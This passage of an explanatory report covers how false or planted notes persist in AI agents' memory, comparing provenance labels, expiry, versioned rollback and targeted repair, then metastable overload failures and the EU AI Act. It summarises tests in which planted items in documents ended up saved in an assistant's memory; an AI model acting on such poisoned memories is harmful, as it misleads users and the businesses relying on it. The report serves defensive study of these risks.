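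Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. The models ended at the same figure because 15 of the 105 relevant requests in Motwani's test were the first to need a particular outside fact, and each required one exchange with the user. Afterward, the assistant kept the fact as the user's own statement. The number of these exchanges therefore depends on how many new outside facts the assistant needs, not on how many requests it handles.

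Showing labels without enforcing them caused more trouble for the cautious models, such as Gemini, which completed only 70% of requests on its own. When the memory system merged a user's answer with an older untrusted note, the merged note inherited the untrusted label, and the model repeated its question to the user. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate fixed this.

### Expiry dates and raw records

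An expiry date limits how long a false note can do harm, even if nobody discovers it, but it also deletes true notes. In Motwani's test, untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. With the defense, three of the models lacked a needed detail in 1% to 4% of requests, up from none.

An agent can check its lessons against raw records, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, but reading all the records is expensive. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a comparison by Spencer in which reading the full history worked as well as or better than using a memory over a short period. Over a long period, a layered memory cost about half as much to read as the full history and was not reliably less accurate.

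### What remains after the source is deleted

Suppose 20 tasks a day read a false memory, and one in ten of them writes a note derived from it. By day 14 the agent has written

20 × 0.1 × 14 = 28 derived notes.

Deleting the original on day 14 leaves all 28 first-generation notes in place. If each is then read by one task a day, they can mislead 28 tasks a day, more than the original did. If each had been read at that rate since it was written, and one in ten of those tasks had again written a note, there would already be about 20 second-generation notes.

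A versioned store keeps dated copies of the whole memory, so the shop can undo an error by restoring the copy from before it. This removes every later note, whatever its generation, without anyone having to trace the error's effects. But if the agent writes 50 notes a day, the shop loses more than 600 good notes along with the bad ones.

Labeling each note in an assistant's memory with its source makes a narrower repair possible. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, the assistant's notes couldn't be traced to those documents, and 67% to 93% of the planted items it had saved remained in its memory. With labels, none remained. Motwani did not measure how many good notes were lost along with the planted items.

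Ordinary memory products also keep using items affected by a change to their source. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or replaced source items in six memory systems, and between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their method withdraws all the affected items, provided the provenance records are complete, and then tries to rebuild them from what is still valid. Rebuilding is often impossible. Even an exhaustive attempt replaced only 49% of the candidates after corrections in one data set and 36% in another. After deletions, the figures were 25% and 6%.

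### Does every derived note need repair?

An affected note may still be correct. Suppose an agent concludes that a shipment can leave because at least one of two ports is open. If one port turns out to have been closed all along, the conclusion still holds as long as the other was open.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the difference with a simulated supply-chain assistant. It stored conclusions based on the 24 facts it was given, six of which were false. Only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong, so Zhao and colleagues' percentages probably overstate the number of harmful leftovers.

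But outdated conclusions reduced accuracy. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of related questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they removed the conclusion too.

Such a repair can work even with incomplete provenance. Chae and colleagues had a language model record which memories supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these records reached only half of the downstream conclusions, but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following an equally large set of partly random links reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones. This kind of repair saved less work on chains of lookups where every fact was essential, because almost every affected conclusion needed repair.

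One model used about 100,000 tokens per simulation to record the links, while the more selective repair saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of recomputation. When the rule behind a conclusion is known, ordinary software can log the links with almost no computation.

### A test of rollback

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared several ways to recover after a bad memory has caused a wrong answer. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and identified the faulty memories for each method. All methods used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table's last column combines the previous two by giving the share of all cases that were right after the repair and right again when the researchers repeated the question with the repaired memory.

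| Repair | Model calls | Right after repair | Of these, wrong again later | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 4.0 | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 4.1 | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Let a model judge what to redo | 9.8 | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace the effects and redo only what the answer needs | 5.7 | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Trace the effects and redo nearly every step | 24.0 | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

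Wang and colleagues emphasize their targeted method's 85.3% result. When repairs had to last, the model judge did slightly better than the targeted method, and redoing nearly everything did best but took about four times as many model calls as the targeted method. The failures that came back were mostly outdated memories, which returned in 78% of the cases that the targeted method had first repaired.

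The benchmark provides little evidence about the problem of the 28 notes. The benchmark contained 143 derived memories that might have needed removal, but the method classified 141 as having other support and removed none. It counted a memory as supported if a single unaffected source backed even part of it. The test also specified which memory was faulty, whereas real operators have to find it first.

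A rollback can't trace an error through a connection that nobody recorded. *MemTX* (2026), which applies database techniques to agent memory, acknowledges this limit. In its example, an agent holds a false belief about refund eligibility. The system can revoke the belief and set aside a customer profile based on it, but if the agent has already paid a refund that can't be reversed, the system can only log the payment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that every repair report list the derived items that somebody checked and those that nobody could reach.

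### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some faults continue after the event that triggered them has ended, even though no false information remains. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this pattern. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded. Brooker (2021), a software engineer, highlights the paper's argument that the real cause is this self-sustaining loop, not the triggering event.

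*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache suddenly empties at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Requests time out, users' software sends them again, and the cache may never refill.

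Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, had a long outage of this kind on October 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a fault late the previous evening that deleted the internet address of a database in its Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost regular contact with many of them, because each check-in relied on the database. When the system tried to reconnect to them all, there were so many that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue.

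AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the managing machines, which emptied their queues. All the servers were connected again by 5:28 a.m., but launches of new virtual machines did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the original repair. AWS calls the stuck state "congestive collapse," and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. The later delay was partly due to an ordinary backlog, which shrinks once a system has enough capacity. AWS has since made plans to limit incoming work based on queue length and to test this recovery process.

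Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and operators had to reduce the load directly in more than half. Of the 18 with a published duration, 7 lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. The study covers only failures serious enough for a public report, so its figures don't show how common the pattern is. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) describe it as rare in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*.

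AI agents may be unusually prone to slowdowns that outlast their cause, because their servers rely on a cache of each session's growing context. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran 12 pairs of simulations with identical traffic, except that one run in each pair received five minutes of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end, about 70 minutes later. In two pairs both runs degraded, and in one pair neither did. Slower service kept more sessions open at once, so their contexts no longer fit in the cache and the server had to process nearly everything from scratch.

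Turning away new sessions rarely helped. It restored one of seven runs according to the paper's abstract, and two of eight according to its introduction. Pausing some sessions already under way restored every run within six minutes.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses one kind of lasting error, the feedback loop, in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations," and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. The Act does not prescribe a particular method, such as provenance or versioned stores. One of its recitals adds that monitoring after release helps providers deal with risks from systems that keep learning.

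The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so the shop's refund agent would normally fall outside it. The wording also fits a model that retrains on its own decisions better than an agent that changes its notes but never its weights. Saving notes arguably counts as learning, since it changes how the agent behaves, but the article doesn't mention memory.

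The requirement does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. The second date is a year later than the one in *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the original rules.
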